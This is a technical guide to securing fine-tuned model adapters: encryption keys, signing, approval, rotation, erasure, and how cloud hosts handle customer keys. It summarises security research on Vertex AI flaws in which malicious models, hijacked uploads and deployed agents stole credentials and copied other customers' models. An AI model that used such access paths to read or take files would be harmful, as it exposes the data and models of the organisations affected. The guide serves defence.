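The MLflow key is also a weaker control than the bank's key on Bedrock. Bedrock checks whether each caller may decrypt with the customer's key. AWS says that opening an MLflow App doesn't involve a request to KMS, so users need no permission on the key. The hospital therefore can't use the key to control which employees can open the app, and the log of the key's use lists an AWS service as the caller rather than a person. If the hospital revokes access to the key, a running app continues to work until it next needs the key, for example for maintenance. The hospital also has to choose the key when it creates the app and can't change it later.

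The bucket is a better place to control who can read the adapter. If the hospital sets its own key as the bucket's default, reading the adapter requires permission from both S3 and the key policy. An engineer with access only to the registry can then see that version 7 exists and how it scored, but can't download it.

### Signing the adapter

The hospital should sign the finished adapter before anyone else handles it, so that its servers can later detect a substitute. OpenSSF Model Signing, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, works with any file format. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the tool's first stable release in April 2025.

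The tool computes a hash of every file in the adapter's folder. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The tool then signs the list of hashes with the hospital's private key and saves the result as a small extra file. According to OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool verifies the adapter by checking the signature, computing the hashes again and comparing them with the signed list.

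Signing the whole folder matters because an adapter comes with a settings file, which includes the scaling constant α. Doubling α doubles the adapter's correction to the base model without changing any weights, so a signature on the weight file alone would still be valid.

The hospital can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login identity such as an email address. With Sigstore, the verifier must specify the expected identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise a thief could alter the adapter and sign it under another valid identity. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log that nobody can edit. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default, partly because the log prevents anyone from showing different users different versions of a model unnoticed. This is useful for a model with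 thousands of users, but a hospital with a private adapter may prefer its own key pair because outsiders can see in the log when it signed something and under whose name.

A signature shows which file the signer published but does not encrypt it, so anyone who obtains the signed adapter can read it, and a stolen copy still passes verification. An adapter also gets a valid signature if it was trained on bad data or if someone replaced it with a poisoned version before signing. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that Sigstore's signatures on model files do not cover where the training data came from or what the model outputs.

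The signature is useful only if a failed check stops the adapter from loading, so the hospital should build verification into its servers' loading script. Changing encryption keys does not invalidate the signature, because S3 decrypts the file before returning it and the script receives the same bytes.

### Approval and promotion to production

The new version now waits for approval, perhaps from a clinician and a security engineer. If the hospital uses one of AWS's project templates in SageMaker, approving a version automatically starts its deployment, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. Rejecting a previously approved version makes the template deploy the latest version that is still approved.

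That automatic rollback is convenient when a new version performs badly, but risky when the problem is its training data. Suppose the hospital withdraws version 7 because one patient had not consented to the use of their notes. The template would deploy version 6, which may well have been trained on the same notes. The hospital should therefore reject the older affected versions first and version 7 last. If no approved version is left, the hospital also has to shut down the running model itself.

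An engineer with permission to create a model server can also bypass the registry's approval step by pointing the server directly at a file in a bucket. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, treats an empty SageMaker registry as a sign that models are reaching production without review. It recommends limiting who can approve versions. The hospital should also limit who can create servers, and give production servers access only to a bucket that holds approved adapters.

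Running the registry in-house would not remove this problem and would add work. Barking Iguana's *Governed Model Promotion on SageMaker* finds the versions and approvals in self-hosted MLflow well suited to the job, but notes that the team must then maintain the database, backups, logins and audit log.

Many institutions run production in a separate cloud account. The hospital can copy the adapter there and encrypt it under a production key, or leave it where it is and let the production servers decrypt it with the original key. If the hospital copies it, an attacker who breaks into the development account can't reach the production file, but there is one more copy to delete later. For an adapter trained on patient data, the added isolation is probably worth the extra deletion, provided the registry lists both copies.

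Other copies usually do not appear in any registry. An engineer testing the adapter in a notebook leaves a copy on the notebook's disk, and software libraries often cache downloaded files. Merging the adapter into Qwen3-8B produces a 16.4 GB file that looks like an ordinary language model. The adapter's signature does not match the merged file, but a thief can still extract the adapter from it. A merged model therefore needs its own registry entry, signature and key.

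### CryptoTensors, a file format that carries its own access policy

S3 decrypts the file when an authorised person downloads it, so the copy on the notebook's disk has only that disk's protection. CryptoTensors, Zhu and colleagues' extension of the Safetensors format, gives each tensor its own data key and keeps the weights encrypted until a program loads them. The file's header contains the wrapped data keys and an access policy written in the rule language Rego. One part of the policy is for the program that loads the file and the other is for the service that holds the master key.

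Loading works as follows:

1. The loader reads the header. If it finds no key information, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It fetches the key for checking the signature and verifies that nobody has changed the header.
3. It collects facts about the machine, such as a device identifier or an attestation report, and checks them against the local part of the policy.
4. It sends the header and these facts to the key service. If the signature is valid and the facts satisfy the remote part of the policy, the service returns the master key.
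5. It unwraps the data keys and decrypts each tensor when the program first needs it.

The hospital could post such a file on a public website without revealing the weights. But the policy's local check is much weaker than its remote check. Someone who controls the machine can modify the loader to skip the local check, so only the remote check can stop a dishonest operator.

Step 4 also differs from a cloud KMS because the master key leaves the service. A compromised loader could keep the key and decrypt every other file protected by it, so the hospital should use a different master key for each adapter. Old copies of a file also carry old policies, with signatures that are still valid. To tighten the rules for copies already in circulation, the hospital has to make the key service refuse those copies.

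The format's protection against tampering also has gaps. Because of step 1, an attacker who can replace the file with an unencrypted one bypasses the signature check. The signature covers only the header, which holds authentication tags that expose changes to encrypted tensors. The design describes no such tags for tensors left unencrypted. An owner who encrypts only the fine-tuned tensors should therefore also sign the complete folder with OpenSSF Model Signing and make the loading script require a valid signature.

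The measured delays are large for full models. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, an encrypted Qwen3-8B took 27.1 seconds to load, compared with 1.7 seconds for the unencrypted file. Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about eight times, but their measurements for six model sizes range from 6 to 20 times. Saving the encrypted Qwen3-8B took 56% longer and used about 50% more memory than saving the unencrypted file.

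An adapter is much easier to encrypt. A rank-16 adapter on seven matrices in each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers has 504 tensors. At the measured quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, encryption would add about 126 KB to a 175 MB file. Zhu and colleagues loaded and decrypted a single tensor of about 300 MiB, larger than the whole adapter, in 0.4 seconds, so speed is no reason to leave an adapter unencrypted. A better reason for caution is that CryptoTensors is a proof of concept and the hospital would have to supply its own key service.

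### Changing the keys

Many organisations have a rule to rotate, or change, their master keys every year. In AWS KMS, automatic rotation gives a master key new secret material. KMS wraps new data keys with the new material and keeps the old material to unwrap existing ones. The hospital's stored adapter therefore keeps the same ciphertext and wrapped data key. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* says that master keys face little risk of wearing out through overuse, because they encrypt only data keys, but that customers may still have to rotate them to comply with contracts or regulations.

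Moving the adapter to a different master key takes a further step, called rewrapping, in which the storage service unwraps the data key with the old master key and wraps it again with the new one. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) announced an S3 command for this in January 2026. The command usually finishes in milliseconds, whatever the file's size, because it leaves the file's contents unchanged. According to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, it acts only on the current version of a file unless the customer specifies another, and copies in other buckets need their own requests. It also fails on files under Object Lock, which prevents changes for a fixed period and which organisations often use for backups.

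In Azure, the customer's key protects one root key for an entire storage account. When the customer's key has a new version, Azure uses it to rewrap the root key. If the customer has chosen automatic updates, Azure checks for a new version once a day, so Microsoft advises waiting 24 hours before disabling the old one.

None of this helps if the data key itself leaks, perhaps from a server's memory, because a thief can use it to decrypt the file whichever master key wraps the hospital's copy. The hospital has to encrypt the adapter again with a new data key. In S3 it can do this by copying the file onto itself, a method AWS suggests for encrypting existing model files under a customer's key. If the bucket keeps old versions, the hospital must also delete the previous one, which the leaked key can still decrypt.

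Re-encryption works only if the thief does not already have the encrypted file. If the thief has both the key and the file, the adapter is stolen, and the hospital should treat the theft as a possible disclosure of patient data. With CryptoTensors, a leaked master key is just as serious, because the thief can use it to unwrap the data keys in any earlier copy of the file.

### Deleting the adapter

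When version 8 replaces version 7, the hospital usually keeps version 7 for a while in case version 8 fails. Eventually it has to delete version 7, perhaps because a retention period has ended or a patient has withdrawn consent.

Deleting an adapter's registry entry in MLflow does not delete its weights. The entry points to the record of a training run, and deleting the entry leaves that record in place, according to Claudia, who writes a blog about using MLflow. An administrator then has to run a separate clean-up command and tell it where the files are. Without that location, the command clears the database but leaves the weights in storage.

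Even a careful clean-up may miss a backup. The hospital can make the encrypted copies unreadable all at once by destroying their master key, a method called cryptographic erasure.

AWS makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it destroys a key, with 30 as the default. The key stops working almost immediately, but the hospital can cancel the deletion until the period ends. AWS recommends setting an alarm for attempts to use the key during this time, which protects against mistakes and can also reveal a forgotten server that still tries to load the adapter. Azure similarly requires the vault that holds a customer's key to keep deleted keys recoverable for a set period, which nobody can shorten.

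The hospital has to plan for erasure when it chooses its keys. KMS has no record of which files depend on a key, so it is safest to give each adapter its own key and use that key for the adapter's checkpoints and backups too. If the adapter shares a key with the MLflow App, destroying the key also destroys the registry. On Azure, a customer's key usually covers a whole storage account, so the adapter needs either its own account or an encryption scope, a setting that applies a separate key to one container or file.

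Copies of a key can outlast its deletion. If the hospital has replicated the key to other AWS regions, it has to delete every replica. If it keeps the key in AWS CloudHSM, a dedicated hardware module, old backups of the module may still contain it. After rewrapping, an old version of the adapter may still depend on the previous master key, so the hospital has to destroy that key too.

Cryptographic erasure doesn't remove plaintext copies of the adapter, which remain in the memory of any running server and on the laptop of any engineer who downloaded it. It also doesn't affect merged models stored under a different key. The hospital should stop the servers and search for all these copies before it destroys the key. It can find exact copies by comparing file hashes with the signed list, even if the files have been renamed. Hashes won't identify merged models or adapters saved in another format,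 so the hospital also has to ask the people who worked on the adapter.

CloudTrail records when the hospital scheduled the key's deletion and when KMS deleted the key. An auditor can use those entries to confirm that copies encrypted under that key were erased, but for plaintext copies the only evidence is the hospital's own record of where it searched for them.

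## Flaws in Google's Vertex AI that exposed fine-tuned models

Vertex AI, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is Google Cloud's service for training and running models. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers found several ways to read customers' data on the service, including fine-tuned models, without breaking any encryption. In most cases they took over an identity that already had access to data in Google's storage.

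Most of this research comes from Unit 42, a team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products and promotes them in the team's reports. The researchers demonstrated the attacks in test environments, and none of their reports describes a real theft.

A Google Cloud customer keeps its data and permissions in a project. Software acts there through a service account, which is an identity for a program. Google creates and manages service agents, which are service accounts that let its services access the customer's data. When a customer deploys a model, Vertex AI runs it in a tenant project, a Google-owned project that hosts the machines serving that customer.

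### A malicious model that could copy other models

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in 2024, describes two flaws. An attacker could exploit one of them only if they already had permission to create custom training jobs in the victim's project. These jobs ran as a service agent that could read, change and delete everything in the project's storage buckets and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An engineer who was supposed to train on one dataset could therefore read all of them.

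Exploiting the other flaw required no access to the victim's project. An attacker could put a malicious model on a public site and wait for someone in the victim's organization to deploy it. Unit 42 deployed such a model in its own test project. The model's code ran under a read-only service account, but it could still copy every other model deployed from the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An attacker could therefore obtain files that the customer could not download, because Google's console did not let customers export those language models.

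Unit 42 warns that a thief could use the adapters to replicate a customer's tuning, though the thief would also need the base model.

Google fixed both flaws, as SC Media also reported. Unit 42 does not explain how.

### Deployed agents that could read every bucket

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, such as a database search. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, examines agents that customers run on Vertex AI. By default, these agents used an identity called a service agent, which could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. An attacker who controlled an agent's code, for example because the customer had deployed an agent written by someone else, could extract the service agent's credentials and read the buckets directly, including any adapters or training records stored there.

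The credentials also gave access to some of Google's private software. Google told Unit 42 that other controls prevent anyone from using this identity to alter the software its customers run.

In January, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber, another security vendor, had already criticised the same default in *Double Agent*. They described how an employee with permission to update an agent, but not to read storage, could change the agent's code, take over its identity and read the buckets. They found a similar problem in Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads work across a group of machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could become an administrator of one of those machines and use its service agent to read and write the project's storage. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

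The problem is a default setting, not a particular software version. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain what these identities do and advised customers to replace the default one with their own service account. It also changed how agents are deployed, so Unit 42's demonstration may no longer work as published. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* still lists the default service agent as an option. Customers who use it should check the agent's current permissions, which Google publishes.

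### Model uploads sent to an attacker's bucket

In June 2026, Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* described a flaw in google-cloud-aiplatform, the Python SDK for Vertex AI. If a developer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the SDK used one with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker who owned a bucket with that name would receive the model.

The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked only if the victim had not specified a bucket and did not yet have a default one in that region, which is common in new projects.

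The attacker could keep a copy of the model and replace the original with a malicious file. When the victim deployed the malicious file, the attacker's code ran on Google's servers and could steal an access token, a temporary credential for the service account. In Unit 42's test, the token also gave access to the files of other models in the same tenant project, including one complete model with its trained weights.

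Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the latest at the time of testing, and reported it to Google on 5 March. Google gave it the highest severity rating within five days. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket's name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks who owns the bucket. Releases between 1.140.0 and 1.144.0 would have lacked both fixes.

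According to The Hacker News (2026), Unit 42 saw no real attacks, and the flaw had no CVE number (an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws) when the report came out. Companies that search for outdated software by CVE number may therefore miss it. The kit runs on the customer's side, so developers have to update every copy, including those in notebooks and automated training jobs.

On 20 February, two weeks before Unit 42 reported the upload flaw, Google published a bulletin about a similar flaw it had fixed. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists it as CVE-2026-2473, which also involved predictable bucket names and could allow model theft. It affected Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for tracking training runs, from version 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0. Google says customers do not need to take any action.

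The stolen token belonged to a service account called custom-online-prediction, which was also the name of the account in the 2024 malicious-model test. Google had fixed the specific flaws described in *ModeLeak*, yet two years later an account with that name could again read other deployed models. The 2026 fixes that Unit 42 lists cover only uploads. Unit 42 does not say whether Google has since restricted the account, so customers cannot assume that models in one project are isolated from each other.

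### Why a stolen identity receives plaintext

On Google Cloud, each project has a service agent that encrypts and decrypts stored files. Customers who use their own keys give this agent permission to use them. According to Google Cloud, people and programs then open files as usual, and the agent decrypts them automatically as long as the key is enabled and the agent still has permission.

Anyone reading the file therefore needs permission for the file but not for the key. An attacker who takes over a service account with that permission gets the file in plaintext.

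AWS also requires anyone reading from Amazon S3 to have permission to decrypt with the customer's key, as with the hospital's adapter. AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* points out that if one team mistakenly opens a bucket to the wrong users, those users' downloads still fail unless the team that controls the key has given them access too.

### Whether a customer-managed key would have helped

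The table compares Google's system with a key policy that checks each reader, as S3 does.

| Attack | Google's customer-managed key | Policy that checks each reader |
|---|---|---|
| Custom training job (2024) | No | Yes, for files under keys the job cannot use |
| Malicious model (2024) | Probably not | Only if models have separate identities and keys |
| Deployed agent (2026) | No | Yes, if the policy excludes the agent |
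| Hijacked upload (2026) | No | No for the uploaded model; for other models, as with the malicious model |

The training job and the deployed agent both read buckets in the customer's own project, and Google's storage would have decrypted the files for them under any working key. A policy that checked each reader could have blocked them, but only if the customer had used several keys. For example, if a hospital protects its patient notes and finished adapters with the same key, a training job that needs the notes must have permission to decrypt with that key. The key therefore does not stop the job from reading the adapters.

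The malicious model is harder to assess because it read files in Google's tenant project. *CMEK*, Google Cloud's guide to customer-managed keys on the platform, says that the customer's key covers the files of deployed models, but that the customer must let the platform's service agent encrypt and decrypt with it. Unit 42 does not report testing a model protected with a customer's key. Checking each reader's identity would not have helped much, because the models shared a service account, and an account that may use a key to load one model can decrypt every other model under that key.

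The hijacked upload sent the model to the attacker's bucket, where a key the victim had set on its own buckets would not have applied. The victim could have kept the contents secret by encrypting the file before uploading it, but would then have needed its own software to decrypt it on the server.

Google also offers an alternative, customer-supplied keys, which the customer sends with the request. A stolen identity alone is not enough to read a file encrypted this way. However, any service that has to load the model unattended also needs the key, and an attacker who controls that service may be able to take it.

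A customer-managed key is more useful for cutting off access after an attack. Google's guide says that disabling the key automatically undeploys a model, but doesn't say how quickly. AWS's documentation for Bedrock is less clear about the effect of disabling a key. Google also recommends keeping keys in a separate project, so that an attacker who becomes an administrator of the model's project can't change the key's permissions. The attacker can still read files through Google's storage.

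A customer should also check that its model supports customer-managed keys during tuning. For generative models, Google's guide lists only BERT, T5 and image generation on GPUs, and it excludes tuning on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

### Narrower identities

The most direct remedy is to give each job, model and agent its own identity with access only to the files it needs. Google Cloud lets customers attach their own service account to a training job or a deployed model. For a deployed model, customers must attach the account themselves, because changing the permissions of Google's service agents does not affect the account that serves predictions. The customer's account replaces the default one, so attaching one would probably have limited what the malicious model could read, though Unit 42 does not report testing this.

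A project can have only 20 custom accounts per region for each service, so a company with many models may have to use the same account for several of them. For batch predictions, Vertex AI uses its own service agent to reach storage, even if the customer has set a custom account.

Google has introduced a newer option, Agent Identity, which gives each agent a separate identity. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that by default an agent can reach its own logs, sessions and memories, as well as the models it calls. Reading a storage bucket requires further permission. Google Cloud also ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate, so a thief can't use a stolen token outside the agent's trusted environment. This would make the credential theft described in *Double Agents* much less useful, but malicious code inside the agent could still use the agent's legitimate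 access.

### Separate projects and safer files

Unit 42 recommends separating test environments from production and letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones. A malicious model deployed in an otherwise empty test project would have no valuable models to copy. The customer can move a model to production after approving it in a model registry. Testing may still miss code that activates later, so narrow permissions matter in production too.

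The attack on uploads relied on code hidden in a pickle file. If the victim's server had accepted only Safetensors, the substituted file could not have stolen a token. The attacker would still have had a copy of the model and could have substituted altered weights, though a signature check at loading would catch the substitution.

A safe weight format would not have stopped the malicious model in *ModeLeak*, because Unit 42 had changed the software package that ran the model, not the weights. Customers therefore have to vet that package as well. They should take the same care with agents, because Vertex AI can package an agent's code with pickle, although it also accepts ordinary source code or a customer-built container.

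For uploads, the customer should install version 1.148.0 or later and name a bucket that it owns.

### Network limits and alerts

Stolen weights or credentials are of little use to an outside attacker who cannot get them out. Google's VPC Service Controls can block a deployed agent from the public internet while still letting it reach approved Google services. A similar block on the model server in *Pickle in the Middle* would have stopped the demonstration code from sending its token to an outside address, though the code could still have used the token from inside. Customers who route their agents through Agent Gateway, Google's product for controlling agents' traffic, cannot use VPC Service Controls for those agents.

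A customer can also set alerts for unusual decryption. On Google Cloud, the key's log alone may not identify a thief, because the storage service agent decrypts files for every requester. Comparing it with the storage access log shows which account requested each file. A training job that opens finished adapters, or an agent that suddenly lists every bucket, should trigger an alert even if it transfers little data.

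These logs may not show reads inside Google's tenant project, where the malicious model found the other models. For agents, Shparaga and Hasson recommend Google's Agent Engine Threat Detection, which monitors running agents for suspicious behaviour.

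## What a customer's key cannot reach when the vendor owns the base model

On Bedrock, a deployer can fine-tune another company's model and encrypt some of the resulting files with its own key. Fireworks AI, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offer similar services, but the files a customer's key covers and the effect of revoking it differ by company.

### Four hosts compared

Fireworks AI mainly hosts open models. Customers can connect a key from AWS, Google Cloud or Azure to protect their training datasets and the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The key does not cover the finished adapter, the file a thief would want most, although Fireworks AI describes support for this as "coming soon". A customer who destroys the key today therefore makes the intermediate checkpoints unreadable, but not the finished adapter.

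Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, now as part of a product called Foundry. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, which seems to date from 2024, says that Azure's storage service encrypts fine-tuned models with either Microsoft's key or the customer's. A customer who revokes its key can no longer fine-tune or deploy models, but the models it has already deployed keep answering prompts until someone deletes the deployments. Microsoft's newer Foundry guide says that data under a revoked key become inaccessible until the customer restores the key, but it does not mention running models. Customers should assume that deployed models keep running, and delete the deployments before revoking the key.

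Google's guides are inconsistent about whether a customer's key can protect a fine-tuned Gemini model. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes an optional field for the key, but Gemini is not on the list of supported models in Google's guide to customer-managed keys. A customer could run a small tuning job with a key and check the key's log for any use. The newest models may not be an option, because Google Cloud's list of security controls has an entry for tuning under Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Gemini 2.5 models but not under Gemini 4 Argon.

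With OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, the master key stays in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI says that within an hour of revoking the key, the customer can no longer use its existing fine-tuned models. This is the clearest commitment of the four, but OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service.

| Host | What the customer's key encrypts | Where the adapter is | Can the customer download it? | Who has the plaintext during inference? | What revocation stops |
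|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Datasets and intermediate checkpoints | Fireworks's storage, outside the customer's key | Yes | Fireworks | New training jobs at once and running ones after about five minutes, but not finished models |
| Microsoft | Training files and fine-tuned models | Azure Storage | No | Microsoft | New fine-tuning and new deployments, but not running models |
| Google | Datasets and stored model files; unclear for tuned Gemini models | Google's storage, by default in the region of the tuning job | No | Google | Deployed models, after an unstated delay |
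| OpenAI | Stored customer content, including fine-tuned models | OpenAI's storage | No | OpenAI | Use of fine-tuned models, within an hour |

These details change quickly. In July 2026 Fireworks AI supported only AWS keys and one fine-tuning method. A month later it accepted keys from three clouds and supported three methods.

A key for the adapter does not necessarily cover the prompts people send to it. On Fireworks, the customer's key does not encrypt inference requests or responses. Google Cloud stores some conversations so that users can resume them, for up to 24 hours in one API and seven days in another. Customers have to set up a separate "serving profile" to encrypt those conversations with their own key.

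If customers cannot download an adapter, they can share it only in ways the host supports. Microsoft lets them copy a fine-tuned model to other regions and subscriptions, but only within their own Azure tenant. A developer complains in the OpenAI forum thread *How to allow other API keys to use my fine-tuned model?* that clients with their own OpenAI accounts cannot use the model central to the developer's product.

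### Why the base weights stay under other keys

A host usually keeps the base model in memory and serves many customers from the same copy. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes this setup on Vertex AI, where the base model service loaded its weights when it started. When a prompt arrived, Google fetched the customer's adapter from a storage bucket and sent it to the base model service along with the prompt. The service applied the adapter for that request only, leaving the base weights unchanged.

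If one customer's key controlled the shared base weights, that customer could switch off the model for everyone else. The host could avoid this by running a separate copy for each customer, but each copy would need its own GPUs, and the host would lose most of the savings that adapters make possible. Vendors that sell access to secret weights also have a commercial reason to refuse, because a customer who controlled the master key could decrypt any copy of the file they obtained.

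The deployer therefore depends on the vendor and the host to protect the base model, without which a stolen adapter will not run.

The customer's key also doesn't control which of the host's employees can reach the adapter. In Google's 2023 design, employees needed a valid business reason, such as debugging or an outage, to enter the project that stored it, and Google logged their requests. The customer has to rely on Google to enforce these rules.

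### Where an external key stops

OpenAI's system shows why keeping the master key outside the host doesn't keep the data secret from the host. In its version of envelope encryption, OpenAI generates each data key and has the customer's KMS wrap it. To use a file, OpenAI has the KMS unwrap the data key and then decrypts the file itself.

The customer can move the master key even further away, for example to hardware in its own building, and have its cloud KMS forward each request there. OpenAI would still receive the readable data key and decrypt the file.

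The customer could instead decrypt the file itself, but would then have to send the plaintext to OpenAI, because OpenAI's GPUs do the computation.

OpenAI also keeps data keys in memory after using them, so customers see far fewer requests in their key logs than messages from their users. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* explains that contacting the customer's KMS for every operation would be slower and more expensive, and that any KMS outage would immediately stop the service. How often OpenAI replaces data keys determines how much data one stolen key would expose, but the FAQ is inconsistent about this interval, giving 24 hours for encryption in one answer and about 60 minutes in another.

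Revocation takes effect when OpenAI's software discards its cached keys and cannot get them back. The customer's KMS can refuse new requests but cannot make the software delete a key it has already cached. The one-hour limit at OpenAI and the five-minute limit at Fireworks therefore depend on the host's software working as described.

Hosts also respond differently when they cannot reach the customer's key. Fireworks's training jobs fail if the customer's KMS is unreachable for longer than the five-minute cache lasts. Google rejects requests for data encrypted under an external key it cannot reach, and access can take up to ten minutes to resume once the key is available again.

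### "We hold the key, so we control the model"

A deployer's security team might use this argument to reassure its board, and the argument is right about some kinds of control. The deployer can revoke its key to stop the host from opening stored files again, which is useful if the host suffers a breach or the two companies fall out. The deployer also gets a log of key requests in its own cloud account, where the host cannot edit it. At Fireworks, this log includes requests that fail after revocation, so the deployer can check that its KMS is refusing them.

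Cryptographic erasure works too, but only on copies that the host encrypted under the deployer's key. It would not erase finished adapters at Fireworks or anything left on the system disks of Azure's serverless training machines, which Microsoft encrypts with its own keys.

A customer's key does not protect a running model, because the host has the model, the prompts and the answers in plaintext. The key also does not let the customer protect the base model from theft or stop the vendor from changing or withdrawing it.

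A customer can use its key to stop the host from loading the adapter, but cannot use it to make the host load the adapter. A contract that gives the customer "full control" of its encryption keys may therefore include no commitment to keep the model available next year.

### When the vendor retires the base model

Suppose a lender fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to summarise loan applications and protected the result with OpenAI's key management. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule as their base models, according to OpenAI's list of retirements, so the lender's model would shut down that day too.

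The lender got three months' notice. In its policy, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and GPT-5 customers got six. OpenAI does not explain the shorter period for GPT-4.1.

After the shutdown, the lender's KMS key could still unwrap the adapter's data key if OpenAI requested it, but OpenAI will no longer run the model through its standard service. The lender cannot download the adapter. Even if it could, the adapter would be useless without GPT-4.1's weights, which the lender does not have.

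The lender cannot wait until after GPT-4.1 shuts down to train a replacement at OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped letting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there start doing so, and in July it also excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown.

The lender still has several options:

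- **Use a newer model without fine-tuning.** OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A newer model may do the job well with only instructions and a few examples, but the lender has to test this on its own loan applications.
- **Ask for dedicated capacity.** OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange continued access after a shutdown. Customers have to ask its sales team, and the policy does not guarantee it.
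- **Retrain on Azure.** Microsoft has its own schedule, under which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models can run for a year after training on GPT-4.1 ends. The lender would have to upload its training data and train a new adapter. Microsoft published this schedule before OpenAI's October notice, so the lender should confirm it first.
- **Move to an open model.** This also means training a new adapter, but no vendor can retire the lender's copy of the base model.

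All four are easier if the lender has kept its training data, settings and a fixed set of test questions. It should also save the old model's answers to those questions before the shutdown. It can then compare a replacement's answers with the old ones, but it cannot rerun the old model if a customer later disputes a loan decision.

Once the lender no longer needs the adapter, it can destroy the key to erase the stored copies. It should first download anything else it needs from the same OpenAI project, because revoking the key also blocks access to older batch files and stored responses.

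### Running an open base model instead

A deployer with an open base model can keep the base weights and the adapter together for as long as it likes, and can move them to another cloud or its own premises. Fine-tuning such a model does not necessarily require a large data centre. *Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b Now Available on Managed Compute* (Muralidharan, 2025) describes fine-tuning one of OpenAI's open models on Azure with a single H100, an Nvidia data centre GPU.

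In return, the deployer takes over the vendor's and the host's work. It has to find GPUs for busy periods, install security updates in the serving software, watch for misuse and retest the model after every change. It also has to manage every copy of the adapter, as the hospital with Qwen3-8B did. If it makes a mistake with the key policy or forgets a backup, no other company will correct the error.

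The deployer also has to vet the base model. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that untrusted open models can leak data even when customers run them on their own machines. Cohere sells competing models, so it has an interest in this warning, but the risk is plausible for a model that can use tools or reach the internet. Blocking outgoing connections the model does not need would reduce the risk.

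A deployer that does not want to run its own machines can fine-tune an open model at a host such as Fireworks and download the adapter. The host still has the plaintext while the model runs, but the deployer can leave if the host's terms or security get worse.

### Cohere's Model Vault

If a deployer still wants a vendor to run the model, the best way to solve the secrecy problem is for the host to run it inside a trusted execution environment. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. In September 2026, Cohere announced an encrypted version that it says keeps data secret from both the cloud provider and Cohere.

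According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the encrypted version of Model Vault combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs in confidential computing mode. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* says the service also encrypts the connection between the processor and the GPU, so the machine's operator cannot read data moving between them.

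The customer runs a small proxy program on its own side. Cohere explains that the proxy checks the attestation of the receiving machine, then encrypts the prompt for that machine before sending it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that Intel Trust Authority, Intel's checking service, confirms that the evidence is authentic and that the encryption key belongs to the attested environment. If an administrator redirected the prompt to an ordinary server, the check should fail before the data left the customer.

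Unlike a customer-managed key, this protects against the host's own administrators. But attestation does not show whether the Cohere-approved software secretly logs prompts. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that outside auditors can check. The auditors would also need a way to confirm that the published code produces the same fingerprint as the software on the machine.

Kerner also found it unclear how often the check takes place. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, said that every answer comes with an attestation report. But that report could still contain measurements that the hardware took when the machine started, in which case it would not reveal a program that an attacker had taken over since then. Cohere reduces this risk by starting the machine from a read-only file system.

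The customer still has to trust the makers of the processor and GPU, as well as Intel's checking service. Cohere's *Security Model* excludes attacks that require deep physical access to the hardware, such as probing a chip. An observer can also see when the customer sends requests, how large they are and which model they call.

Cohere's guarantee covers prompts and responses. A deployer with a fine-tuned model should also ask whether Cohere decrypts the adapter only inside the protected environment and who controls the key for the adapter's stored copy. If Cohere can decrypt that copy elsewhere, the protected environment does not keep the adapter secret from Cohere.

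The encrypted version does not guarantee continued service either, because the operator can stop or restart the machine and attestation cannot prevent Cohere from withdrawing a model. The price is also uncertain. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* described the encrypted version as a separately priced beta in August, but Govindassamy told Kerner in September that it cost existing Model Vault customers nothing extra.

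### What EU financial rules require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers the digital services they buy, which would normally include a hosted AI model, as well as those they run. Under Article 28, a firm that uses an outside provider remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations.

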